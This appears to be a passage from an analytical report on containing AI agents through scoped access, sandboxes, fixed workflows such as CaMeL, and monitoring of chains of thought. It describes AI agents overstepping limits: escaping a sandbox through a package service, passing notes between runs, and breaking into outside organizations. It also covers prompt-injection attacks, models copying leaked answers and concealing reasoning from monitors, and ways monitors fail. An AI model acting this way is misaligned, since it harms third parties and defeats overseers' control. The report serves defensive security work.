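A company can restore part of the limit by putting a small program between the agent and the data. Saltzer and Schroeder called this a protected subsystem. Only the subsystem's own procedures can touch the data, and other programs have to call it through fixed entry points. The invoicing company could write a tool that accepts an invoice number and returns that invoice without the customer's name. The tool would hold the database password, so the agent wouldn't need it. If the tool stopped after 20 invoices per task, a misdirected agent could leak at most 20 per task.

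The company would also need a daily limit across all copies of the agent. Otherwise, an attacker could file 50 bug reports with hidden instructions, start 50 fresh copies, and extract 1,000 invoices in total. Even with both limits, an agent may be able to cause harm by combining steps that are harmless on their own.

The essay is therefore most convincing about self-contained work that someone can inspect before it takes effect, and least convincing about agents that operate live systems. Companies will be tempted to let stronger models operate more of these systems.

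### Which kinds of scoping survive an upgrade

| How the company limits access | Class | What to expect from a stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| No usable credential exists, and nobody will issue one to the agent | Fixed limit | It holds until a person grants access |
| A server or small program enforces narrow permissions | Flaw-dependent | It holds unless the agent finds a mistake in the software or its settings |
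| A working password sits where the agent hasn't looked | Flaw-dependent | The agent is more likely to find it, so the company should remove it |
| The agent must ask a reviewer for wider access | Reviewer-dependent | It holds only if the reviewer can still judge what the task needs |
| The agent has a broad role, or an interpreter on its command list, and instructions not to misuse it | Willingness-dependent | Better training may help, but nothing stops a model that disobeys |

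Before an upgrade, the company can go through its logs and revoke every credential that the old model never used. If the new model needs one of them, the agent will get stuck and somebody will notice.

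## Running the agent in an isolated environment

Withholding a password protects only the systems that require it, and the programs a coding agent writes can do harm without one. A sandbox limits the damage by running those programs on an isolated computer. If a script goes wrong at the invoicing company, it should ruin only a disposable copy of the code.

### What a sandbox consists of

The first part of the environment is a barrier around the programs, usually a container or a virtual machine. A container separates a group of programs from the rest of a computer, but all the containers on that computer share one kernel, the core of the operating system that controls memory, files and devices. A flaw in the kernel can therefore let a program out. A container specialist writes in iximiuz Labs' *Thoughts on OpenAI's accidental attack against Hugging Face* that "Containers don't contain". A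 virtual machine has its own kernel, so a program that takes over that kernel is still inside the virtual machine and needs another flaw to get out. Containers start faster and use less memory, which matters to a company that runs thousands of them.

The second part is a set of network rules that limit where programs inside the environment can connect. The third is the few services those rules allow programs to reach. Some access is needed because an agent with no connections often can't do its job.

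OpenAI's research environment before July 2026 had all three parts. According to an OpenAI technical report, each run got its own container with a shell, a browser and a way to install packages, and OpenAI set the network rules separately. Agents weren't supposed to contact public package sites. Instead, Artifactory, a commercial product that OpenAI hosted internally, fetched packages for them on request. Some agents could also read web pages through a cache that applied central rules.

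A package service has to accept requests from inside the sandbox and connect to the outside to fetch anything new. If an agent takes control of the service, it can reach whatever the service can reach, even though the network rules still work as written. The service's code is therefore part of the barrier, even if nobody chose it for security. Each extra service adds another chance of a flaw. If a company allows the sandbox to use five services, and each independently has a 5% chance of containing a flaw the model can use, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%.

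A sandbox is a flaw-dependent control because software and settings enforce every part of it. Removing the network connection brings it closer to a fixed limit, but software still enforces the isolation, and the agent's finished work still has to leave the sandbox.

### The chance that some run finds a flaw

If each of N independent runs has a probability p of finding a flaw that lets the agent escape, the chance of at least one escape is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. This is the same formula as for harm over many actions.

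| Chance per run | 300 runs | 1,000 runs | 20,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 3% | 9.5% | 86% |
| 0.001 | 26% | 63% | over 99.99% |
| 0.01 | 95% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

The last column is plausible. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization that investigated the July incident with OpenAI's cooperation, reports that the experiments launched tens of thousands of agents.

An agent has to look for a flaw before it can find one, so p depends on behavior as well as skill. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to probe their sandbox the longer they worked. In preliminary experiments, it also found that using the instructions and harness from its released products could make agents over a hundred times less likely to compromise systems outside their task. For this willingness-dependent control, the reduction would be like moving from the bottom row of the table to the top one.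 That helps a great deal at 1,000 runs and much less at 20,000.

The formula can also mislead, because runs of the same model against the same sandbox aren't really independent. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the sandbox has a flaw the model can find, and that each run has a 0.01 probability of finding it if it exists. Averaged over both possibilities, p is 0.001, but the chance of an escape in 1,000 runs is about 10%, not the 63% the formula gives, because some run will almost certainly find the flaw if it exists. For a company with many runs, the risk therefore depends mostly on whether the sandbox has any flaw the model can find, and a stronger model can find more of them.

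Escape becomes more likely if runs can share what they find. Suppose that escaping takes two flaws, that a run finds each with probability 0.001, and that agents work one after another. If they can't communicate, a single run has to find both flaws, and the chance of this happening in 1,000 runs is about 0.1%. If agents leave notes about what they find, deleting each agent after its task doesn't erase what it learned, and different runs can find the two flaws. Each flaw has a 63% chance of being found at least once in 1,000 runs, so the chance of an escape rises to 0.63 × 0.63, or about 40%.

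According to Redwood Research, about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 attacked Hugging Face.

### The barriers in the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model could attack software. It ran them without the safeguards that its released products have, so that the results would show the models' full ability. Isolation was therefore the main remaining control. Agents got around it through a permitted internal service, apparently to look for answers to their test tasks. They ran code inside Hugging Face's live systems and downloaded four of its private code repositories.

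| Barrier | What OpenAI relied on it to do | Whether it held |
|---|---|---|
| A container for each run | Keep the agent's programs away from the machine underneath | No. On July 9, two agents separately gained full control of the virtual machine around their sandbox |
| Rules on outbound traffic | Refuse direct connections to the internet | Yes, when one of those agents tried to connect directly |
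| Package service | Supply packages without giving agents the internet | No. It became the main way out |
| Separation between runs | Stop agents on different tasks from affecting each other | No. Agents had been exchanging messages through the package service since May |
| Web cache | Let some agents read the web under central rules | No. In May, agents on an unrelated project used it to write to an outside site |
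| Repairs to the package service in early July | Shut out agents that had taken it over | Briefly. Agents reached the internet again within two days |
| Wall between the package service and the research cluster | Contain a takeover of the service | No. Agents got past it on July 19 |

The outbound rules worked but made little difference, because the agents left by a route the rules allowed. An auditor who checked only those rules would have found nothing wrong. Green (2026), in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, notes that the package service was the only way out OpenAI had permitted. A single exit is easier to guard than five, but an agent can also more easily work out where to look.

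Patching a sandbox after an escape can fail to prevent another. After one escape, OpenAI blocked the flaw it had found, removed a credential that agents shared, and restricted the requests they could make to the service. Agents then used another, previously unknown flaw in the same product.

Agents got past some barriers without discovering anything new. The operating system flaw they used on July 19 was already public, and Green criticizes OpenAI for rebuilding the machine without patching it. That day, agents running a different internal model also regained control of the package service, using material that earlier agents had left behind. By then OpenAI had seen several warning signs, but it did not connect its agents to the break-in at Hugging Face until July 20.

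OpenAI writes that its controls balanced security against usefulness "based on OpenAI's understanding of the threat at the time". Most sandboxes are probably designed this way, and a model upgrade can make that understanding wrong even if the new model is no bigger. The research model that drove most of the activity was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI had trained it to be more persistent and to collaborate with other agents. Those traits made it dangerous to this sandbox, and a company that judged the change by size alone would have missed them.

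### Four incidents in which the internet was already open

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, describes three cases in which Claude reached the internet during a test and broke into real organizations' systems. In September, Anthropic added a fourth case, from January. The four incidents involved seven runs and four models.

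All seven runs took place in environments built by Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills. Anthropic believed that these environments had no internet access and told Claude so in its instructions. But a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the internet open, so there was no barrier for Claude to get past. Neither company knew this until Anthropic's review in July, and the organizations that Anthropic reached hadn't noticed the break-ins either.

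Claude didn't need much skill to do harm. In the three incidents from the July review, it used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. In the most serious case, it gained access to a database with several hundred rows of an organization's real data.

The instructions probably made the problem worse. They described a barrier that didn't exist, and models that encountered real systems often took those systems for part of the simulation. Anthropic first treated this as a reasonable mistake, but later judged it more harshly because Claude had tended to explain away good evidence that the internet was real. Anthropic now asks testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The old wording is false if the network is open, but the new wording still works as long as the model obeys it.

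The first review covered 141,006 runs and found six in which Claude had broken into real systems, or about one in 23,500. A mistake in the settings can therefore persist through a very large number of uneventful runs. These figures don't tell us how often Claude misuses an open connection, because the review covered runs that could have had internet access, and Anthropic doesn't say how many did.

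### Which failure gets worse as models improve

A flaw that takes skill to find becomes more dangerous with almost every model upgrade. But even a weak model can use an open network connection, and if its chance of getting out is already close to one, a stronger model can hardly raise it. The stronger model can do more harm once it is out, though. It may be able to break into well-defended systems, where earlier models found only weak passwords.

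Many mistakes in settings fall between these extremes. A firewall rule may leave a gap that nobody would find by chance but that an agent could find by testing every address. OpenAI warns that groups of agents can find such gaps "with machine speed and comprehensiveness". A company should therefore expect obscure mistakes in its settings to behave more like flaws in code, which a new model may be able to exploit even if the previous one could not.

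The latest official measurement suggests that the skill is rising fast. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on simulated company networks, and its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, gives results for the hardest one, which AISI designed to have no route in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the protected part of the network in every completed run, without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*).

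AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, and no defenders were responding to the attack. The network was small, some Windows protections were off, and its software patches dated from before September. A misconfigured router also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. This error makes the result a weaker measure of skill, but it also shows how easily such mistakes happen, since it occurred even though AISI had built the network with a security company and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had helped review the design.

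GPT-5.6 Sol failed this test completely, yet agents running it took part in the intrusion at Hugging Face. So a model that fails the hardest official test can still do serious harm once there is an opening, especially if a more capable agent has left it instructions.

Breaking into a company's network isn't the same task as breaking out of a sandbox, although the skills overlap. A closer measure is how often models find new flaws in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares that model with GPT-5.6 Sol:

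| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The difficulty labels seem rough, since GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on hard tasks than on easy ones. But success at least doubled at every level except the top. Suppose the invoicing company's old model had a 1 in 1,000 chance of escaping on each bug report. Over 300 reports, the chance of an escape would be 26%. If the chance per report doubled, the total would be 45%, and if it rose 4.5 times, as success did on the easy tasks, the total would be 74%. Nobody knows whether the chance of escaping a particular sandbox rises as much as these scores do, so these figures give the company a reason to reassess the risk but don't forecast it. The zeros in the bottom row are some reason to build the sandbox on the best-defended software available.

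AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a February 2026 estimate that the length of cyber tasks models can complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, or grown nearly sixfold per year. Three months earlier, AISI had estimated a doubling time of eight months. Two models released after February beat both trends. If a company reviews its sandbox only once a year, the model inside may be much better at cyber attacks by the next review.

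A more capable model may be better at escaping a sandbox but less likely to try. SecurityWeek reports that in OpenAI's tests, Astra broke out of a browser's sandbox but was far less prone than GPT-5.6 Sol to bypass safety restrictions. A company could therefore see fewer escapes after an upgrade even though the new model could escape its sandbox more easily. The company would then be relying on the model not to try to escape, perhaps without realizing it.

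### Repairs to isolation

OpenAI's first fix was to strengthen isolation, and it now requires untrusted or high-risk code written by models to run in virtual machines. Anthropic also moved its high-risk internal cyber tests to more strongly isolated environments. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that monitors found no case of a model breaking out of the company's own sandbox software in recent internal tests, although models exploited several mistakes in the settings. None of these led to a compromise outside the sandbox.

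Another fix is to block outbound traffic by default and allow only listed connections. Anthropic did this on its computing clusters. It also asks outside testers to allow only one connection out of a cyber test, to the service that runs the model, and to keep that service's key outside the sandbox. AISI tightened its internet access controls before resuming most of its testing, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

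OpenAI went further and removed the package service from the research environment. High-risk agents there are not allowed to reach the internet, even indirectly through another system that has access. The old design had no rule against indirect access. To apply such a rule, a company has to list every service its agents can reach, then everything those services can reach, and so on until it finds no new connections.

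OpenAI is also adding independent layers of network controls, one at the sandbox and another in the surrounding cluster. Two layers help much less if they share a component. If the same administrator password controls both, an agent that steals it gets past both, and if both run on the same kernel, a single kernel flaw may let an agent past both. OpenAI is therefore also trying to prevent an agent, or a service it has taken over, from changing its own network limits.

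The invoicing company could do much of this with little effort. Its agent needs packages, but a program outside the sandbox could download an approved set and copy it in before each run, so the agent would need no package service. If the agent needed a package outside that set, it would be stuck until a developer added it. If that happened too often, the company could keep a package service but make it read-only and give each run its own credential, which would also make it harder for agents to leave each other notes.

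Official advice is more developed for testing than for everyday use. *Securing AI testing environments*, which the Australian government published in November 2026, recommends limited permissions, short-lived credentials and rehearsed shutdowns, and warns against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. It doesn't cover production environments, where most companies run their agents.

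### How far to rely on a sealed sandbox

OpenAI concludes from its incident that "no single control should ever be assumed to be fully robust". Anthropic believes that its four incidents would not have happened if the environments had been sealed as intended. The companies draw different lessons because their failures were different, and each seems to be right about its own.

Anthropic's claim is plausible because Claude found an open connection and, as far as Anthropic could tell, never deliberately tried to escape. This doesn't show that a sealed environment would contain a model that did try. OpenAI had blocked direct internet access, and its agents got out anyway. Anthropic accepts this point, calling secure infrastructure only one of several layers and admitting that it had been relying largely on the environment's settings.

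The two failures also need different checks. A company can find many open connections by trying to connect to the internet from inside the sandbox, and Anthropic now wants testers to verify the settings before every evaluation. These checks take little effort, and their results don't depend on how capable the agent is. But they can't show that the package service or the kernel has no undiscovered flaws. The company can only search for those flaws with the best tools it has, and search again when a stronger model becomes available.

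It also has to plan for the search to miss something. The secrets that OpenAI's agents found after breaking into the research cluster made the escape worse. Anthropic ran its tests on separate infrastructure with no access to customer data or sensitive internal systems, so its own secrets weren't at risk. But the victims were other organizations, and keeping valuable data out of a sandbox doesn't protect them.

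## Fixing the steps of the agent's work in advance

A sandbox limits what an agent's programs can access, but the agent still chooses what to do inside it, and a stranger's hidden instruction can change that choice. A structured workflow takes some of that choice away from the model. Ordinary code determines which step comes next, and the model handles the parts that need judgment, such as reading a document or wording a reply.

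### Three degrees of structure

In the strictest version, the company writes the whole sequence of steps beforehand. Each call to the model must return a value of a fixed type, such as a number or one of five labels, and the code rejects anything else.

In a looser version, a model writes the plan before it reads any untrusted text, and the plan can't change afterwards. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss. The plan is to read the calendar and then email the boss. Text hidden in a calendar entry can't add a third step or change the recipient, but it can change the email's contents.

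In the loosest version, the model picks each step after reading the result of the last one. Most coding agents work this way.

| Degree | What picks the next step | What a hidden instruction can change |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed sequence with typed outputs | Code that the company wrote | The value in a field |
| Plan fixed before reading | A plan based only on the user's request | The content that the steps handle and, if the plan has branches, which branch runs |
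| Free loop | The model, after each result | Any step, if the model obeys |

The stricter versions are less useful. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that a fixed list of actions leaves most of the work to whoever writes the list, and that an agent can't easily commit to a plan when later steps depend on the results of earlier ones. They also think reliable guarantees are unlikely for general-purpose agents built on the current kind of language model, so they recommend building agents for narrower jobs.

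The harm a typed output can do depends partly on how much information fits in it. A field with n possible values carries at most log₂ n bits, which is 1 bit for a yes or no and about 2.3 bits for one of five labels. A page of free text carries thousands of bits, enough for a complete set of new instructions. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf et al., 2025) ranks output types in this way. The system it describes can let a yes-or-no answer drawn from a stranger's email influence the agent's next step but block free text from doing so.

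### An invoice agent with two fields

Suppose the invoicing company also wants a model to read the bills from its suppliers. Code passes each bill to the model, which has no tools and must return an amount of up to $5,000 and one of 40 supplier codes. The code then finds that supplier's bank account in the company's records and schedules the payment.

Even the most capable adversary in the model's place couldn't pay a stranger, because the account numbers come from the company's records. It couldn't email the bill to anyone either, because no step sends email. But it could still do the following:

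- return an amount that is too high or too low
- choose the wrong supplier, so that the money goes to a company that isn't owed it
- return a normal-looking answer for a document that isn't a bill, or for a bill the company has already paid
- hide a message in the digits of the amounts

At 200 bills a month, wrong amounts could cost the company up to $1 million, so the limit is firm but doesn't protect the company much. A listed supplier also has a motive to hide instructions in its bill to pay a higher amount. If the code compared each amount with the purchase order, the possible loss would be much smaller.

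A message hidden in the payment amounts is a lesser worry, because a model with least privilege, meaning only the access its task requires, would have no password to leak. A model that did have a 20-character password could send it to a supplier in nine payments, since an amount in whole cents up to $5,000 has 500,000 possible values, or about 19 bits.

### How CaMeL separates control from data

Many tasks are too varied for a fixed sequence of steps. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, is a design for the middle degree of fixing steps in advance. It builds on the programmer Simon Willison's 2023 proposal to split an agent into two models. One plans the work and uses tools but never sees untrusted text, and the other reads untrusted text but has no tools. Debenedetti and colleagues found that, under this proposal, hidden text could still make the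 second model return the wrong email address, and the agent would then send a document there.

In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) explains the fix using the example of a user who asks an agent to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder.

1. The planning model sees the request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program fetches the email, extracts the address and sends the reminder.
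2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It stores the email in a variable that the planning model can't read.
3. The second model, called the quarantined model, reads the email and must return something in the form of an email address.
4. The interpreter labels every value with its source and with who may read it. The address came from an untrusted email, so it is untrusted too.
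5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, which is a small function that allows or denies the call. In this example, the reminder can go to a trusted address without further checks, but the user has to approve any other address.

The first three steps keep untrusted text from changing the plan. The labels and policies restrict where the data can go.

### Benchmark results and cost

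AgentDojo is a benchmark of 97 ordinary tasks in office work, Slack, banking and travel, with hidden instructions meant to divert the agent. In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) compare CaMeL's published results on this benchmark, using GPT-4o, with their own run of an undefended agent. No attack succeeded against CaMeL, while 57.7% succeeded against the undefended agent. But when nobody was attacking, CaMeL completed far fewer tasks, 53.6% compared with 83.0% for the undefended agent. Under attack, the two completed similar shares, at 54.5% and 50.0%.

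The number of tasks CaMeL completes has varied a lot in other researchers' runs. An adapted version in *SecureClaw* (2026) again stopped every attack but completed only 29 of the 97 tasks. In *CaMeLoT*, Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) ran CaMeL with Claude Haiku 4.5, and it completed 49. Some failures came from plans that didn't do what the user wanted, which a better planning model might avoid. In others, the policies blocked a task even though the run contained no attacks.

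CaMeL's score of zero successful attacks is weaker evidence of its security than it seems, because Bhagwatkar and colleagues got the same score with a much simpler defense. In their defense, another model removes suspicious text from everything the agent reads, and the agent completed 74.1% of tasks. They conclude that the attacks in such benchmarks are too weak. Since a filter that can be fooled also scored zero, the case for CaMeL has to rest on how it works.

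### Changes in later designs

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft designed a planner called FIDES that chooses its steps one at a time. It hides a result only if the result is less trusted or more confidential than what the planner has already seen. On AgentDojo, FIDES allowed no real injections with policy checks on and 21 with them off, compared with 152 for an ordinary agent. Hiding data therefore isn't enough if the planner can choose to look at it.

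With GPT-4o and policy checks, FIDES completed an average of 50% of tasks across the four areas. An ordinary agent completed 42% under the same checks and 84% without them. Switching to a stronger model, OpenAI's o1, raised FIDES's score on travel tasks from 41% to 68%. The benchmark runs didn't use the typed answers described above, so they don't show how safe those answers are.

CaMeL's policies check one tool call at a time, so it is hard to write a rule about the whole run, such as "get approval before cutting a computer off from the network." Nikolaou and colleagues' extension checks every path through the program before the first step runs. It caught all seven unsafe plans they wrote, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. They chose rules that CaMeL can't easily express, so this result doesn't show how often this limitation matters in practice.

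Another gap appears when agents give each other work. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found that text one agent treats as data can reach the next agent as part of its instructions. Averaged over five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% when each agent had its own CaMeL. The attacks that still succeeded all crossed between agents in this way, and none succeeded once the researchers made agents pass data and instructions separately. If the invoicing company had one agent sort bug reports and another fix the bugs, giving each agent its own CaMeL wouldn't be enough.

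Agents that work by looking at a screen are harder to plan for, because the planner has to anticipate what the screen might show. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planner wrote out a branch for each possibility. The plans averaged 41 tool calls, compared with about 5 on AgentDojo. The protected agent kept up to 57% of the performance of an ordinary agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it could try each task five times, but 28% when it had only one try.

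### What the guarantee covers

CaMeL guarantees that text the agent reads during a task can't add a step to the plan. If the labels and policies are right, untrusted data also can't reach the parts of a tool call that a policy protects. More persuasive text or a more gullible model wouldn't weaken either guarantee.

Even when the steps are fixed, the content can be wrong. Costa and colleagues describe an email that makes the quarantined model return an empty summary, which the agent then sends on as planned. False content can also determine which branch of a plan runs. Steps that are each permitted can also add up to something the user prohibited. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) shows this with invoice data sent to an auditor.

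Someone also has to write and update the policies. Willison, who calls CaMeL the first credible defense of its kind, is nervous about anything that requires end users to think about security policies.

For a company replacing its model, the most important gap is that the separation protects against text from strangers but not against the planning model. That model writes the program, so if it misreads the request or oversteps, only the policies can stop it. In one of Nikolaou and colleagues' tests, the user asked the agent to skip an approval and isolate a computer immediately. The planning model planned to do so, and the simplified version of CaMeL allowed it. A fixed sequence doesn't have this weakness because no model writes the steps.

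### The pressure to drop the structure

A structured workflow lowers task completion less when the model is stronger, but it also seems less necessary. On a benchmark of multi-step professional tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that giving each agent its own CaMeL lowered completion by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. When they separately tested attacks on agents without CaMeL, 36.1% succeeded against GPT-4.1 and none of 949 against GPT-5.5. A manager could reasonably conclude from these figures that, with a strong model, the structure lowers completion by 13 points and prevents no attacks.

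A test by Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, seems to support that manager. In July 2026, it ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each against several coding agents. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 or Claude Sonnet 5 in auto mode, where an automatic reviewer checks the agent's actions. Against GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex, with its own automatic review, 5.83% succeeded.

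Anthropic commissioned the test and published the results. Trajectory Labs had tuned the attacks on an older Claude model, and OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer shortly before Anthropic published. The comparison between the companies may therefore be out of date.

The test also gives little evidence about Claude's automatic reviewer, because most of the resistance came from the models. With the reviewer off, attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average. There were more attacks left for Codex's reviewer to stop, since 19.03% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol when the agent ran with full access.

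Zero successes in 720 independent attempts would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%, at the 95% confidence level. But the attempts weren't independent, because each of the 72 scenarios ran ten times. If each scenario counts only once, up to about 4% of similar scenarios might succeed. A fixed set of scenarios also doesn't test attackers who adapt to what they see.

In Peters-Gill and colleagues' test, GPT-5.5 without CaMeL and GPT-4.1 with the improved CaMeL both had an attack success rate of 0.0%. GPT-5.5 read the hidden instructions and didn't follow them, but a new attack or a new version of the model could change that. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating its zero as immunity, and cite large-scale red-teaming that succeeded against every leading model it tested. GPT-4.1 often follows such instructions, but CaMeL kept them away from the model that planned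 the work. CaMeL's guarantee also covers attacks that nobody has thought of yet, as long as its assumptions hold.

### Which workflows survive an upgrade

A fixed sequence of steps with typed outputs is close to a fixed limit on what the agent can do, because the steps needed for other actions don't exist. A stronger model doesn't weaken that limit. But if a person or another model checks the values in the fields, that protection depends on the reviewer, and a stronger model could return wrong amounts that are harder to spot. Comparing the amounts with the purchase order is better because it doesn't rely on anyone's judgment.

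A plan fixed before reading is a flaw-dependent defense against strangers. It relies on the interpreter, the labels and the policies, so the company should check all three before an upgrade. Against the model that writes the plan, the defense is willingness-dependent except where a policy applies.

When an agent chooses its own steps, its resistance to prompt injection depends on the model refusing to follow injected instructions. This is true even if no injection succeeded in testing, so the company has to test again with each new model.

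The invoicing company's coding agent probably needs to choose its steps as it works, because nobody can plan a bug fix before looking at the code. But it doesn't have to read the customer's words. A quarantined model could reduce each report to an invoice number, an expected total and an actual total, and pass only those to the coding agent. Some reports would lose important details this way, so a developer could read those and restate the problem for the agent.

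## Monitoring the agent's actions and reasoning

The invoicing company's coding agent chooses its own steps, so the company can't rule out every harmful step in advance, but it can have a monitor watch for them. A monitor works only if it can tell harmful steps from ordinary ones, so it is a reviewer-dependent control.

### How a monitor decides

A monitor can read the agent's actions (its tool calls and their results), its outputs (such as a closing summary), and its chain of thought. The company that trained the model can usually read all of this, but its customers may get only a summary of the chain of thought.

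The monitor turns what it reads into a score. Often a second model estimates how likely it is that something is wrong, but ordinary software can also do the scoring. Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026), in *CURA*, built a monitor of the second kind for agents that operate a desktop computer. At each step t it combines six signals, such as how much the agent writes and how often it talks of trying another approach, into a step score S. It also keeps a running total W:

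W_t = max(0, W_{t−1} + S_t − 0.5)

One odd step hardly moves the total, but a series of them pushes it up until it reaches a threshold and sets off an alarm. Kumar and colleagues set the threshold using successful runs, so that false alarms would stay within a chosen limit. A stricter limit means more misses:

| Limit on false alarms | Successful runs flagged | Failed runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
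| 5% | 2.4% | 28.2% |
| 10% | 6.6% | 42.3% |
| 20% | 15.9% | 60.6% |

This monitor looks for failed tasks, but the same trade-off applies to misconduct. Suppose 20 of the invoicing company's 1,000 runs contain misconduct and its monitor performs as in the middle row. It catches about 8 of the 20 and raises 65 false alarms. With the looser threshold in the bottom row, it catches about 12 and raises 156 false alarms. The company would have to investigate about 90 more false alarms to find about four more real cases.

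The right alarm threshold also depends on the agent's model. When Kumar and colleagues replaced the model that planned the agent's work with a stronger one and kept the same monitor, the false-alarm rate tripled, because the monitor had learned what the old model's normal work looked like. A company in this position will probably raise the threshold until the number of alarms is manageable, but unless it measures again, it won't know how much more the monitor now misses.

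Monitors that judge each action before it takes effect can prevent harm, but they have to be fast, and every false alarm interrupts the work. Monitors that review the record later can consider the whole run, but the harm may already have happened. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* sets a goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Although that is quick for people, an agent can do a great deal in an hour.

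### Why the written reasoning helps

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) used 13 evaluations across 24 environments to compare what monitors can learn from each kind of material. Some evaluations changed one thing in the agent's surroundings, such as adding a hint, and tested whether a monitor could tell that the change had affected the answer. Others used problems that can be solved in only a few ways, and the monitor had to identify which one the agent had used. In the rest, the monitor had to predict a measurable property of the result, such as whether the agent had cheated.

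In almost every setting, monitors that read the agent's reasoning did much better than monitors that saw only its actions and final outputs. Agents that reasoned for longer were also easier to monitor. Monitoring the reasoning worked poorly on one test of sycophancy, in which an agent adjusts its answer to please the user.

An agent's reasoning is informative mainly when the agent has to write out steps to get its result. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, trained small Qwen models on math problems whose prompts leaked the answer. When the prompt stated the answer directly, the models could copy it while writing what looked like an ordinary solution, and a much larger monitor often missed this. The monitor caught the models when recovering the answer took several steps of arithmetic, because they wrote those steps down.

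Stronger models may be harder to monitor because they can do more without writing it down. To test this, OpenAI trained a family of models of increasing size and compared them at equal ability. A smaller model that reasoned for longer was generally easier to monitor than a larger one that reasoned briefly. A company could therefore choose the smaller model to make monitoring easier, but it would spend more on computing and get slightly worse results. OpenAI calls these drawbacks a monitorability tax. However, OpenAI trained each model only once, and one of the middle sizes didn't fit the trend.

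An upgrade may therefore make an agent easier to monitor if the new model reasons for longer than the old one, or harder if it reaches the same answers in fewer words. A company can't tell which to expect from release notes about benchmark scores.

### Whether an agent can outgrow its monitor

In January 2026, METR found that when monitors could not see the agent's reasoning, the ratio of agent capability to monitor capability predicted how often they missed misconduct.

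OpenAI's study suggests that a weaker monitor can make up some of the difference by thinking for longer. More capable monitors did better, but so did monitors that spent more time thinking, especially when they could read the agent's reasoning. This may have limits. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, stronger trained models were harder to catch because their written solutions looked better, and a monitor with five times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) did only slightly better. However, all the models in those experiments were far weaker than today's agents.

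A capable agent might also learn to write misleading reasoning on purpose. This would require control over its reasoning, which OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* (March 2026) tested in 13 models. It gave them more than 13,000 tasks, each with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to use only lowercase letters or avoid certain words. The models complied between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. They often continued to break the instruction after noting in their reasoning that they were doing so.

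Larger models had somewhat more control over their written reasoning, which is worrying because such control could help them hide a plan. But longer reasoning and further training both reduced it, and in one small model it fell by more than a factor of ten during training. Telling models that they were being monitored raised their scores only slightly. Writing in lowercase is very different from hiding a plan, though, and OpenAI acknowledges that its tests could overestimate or underestimate that ability. It also doesn't know why control is so low or whether it will stay low.

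OpenAI planned to publish these scores with its new models, starting with GPT-5.4 Thinking. Results since then don't show a simple rise with each generation. Cheng (2026) reports in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that Gemini 3.1 Pro controls its reasoning better than any other current model, and that Gemini models generally do so better than OpenAI's. Nobody knew this when Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, because the test didn't exist yet. So a company that switches to another developer's model could lose more of its monitor's reliability than one that upgrades within the same family, even if the two new models are equally capable.

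### When capability is not the obstacle

Sometimes a monitor fails because it lacks the right information or guidance on what to check. *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) studied this with cases in which one customer's data can leak to another. A user asks an assistant for a personal detail, such as their delivery address, and the assistant gives either the user's own address or someone else's. The monitor reads the exchange and approves or blocks it.

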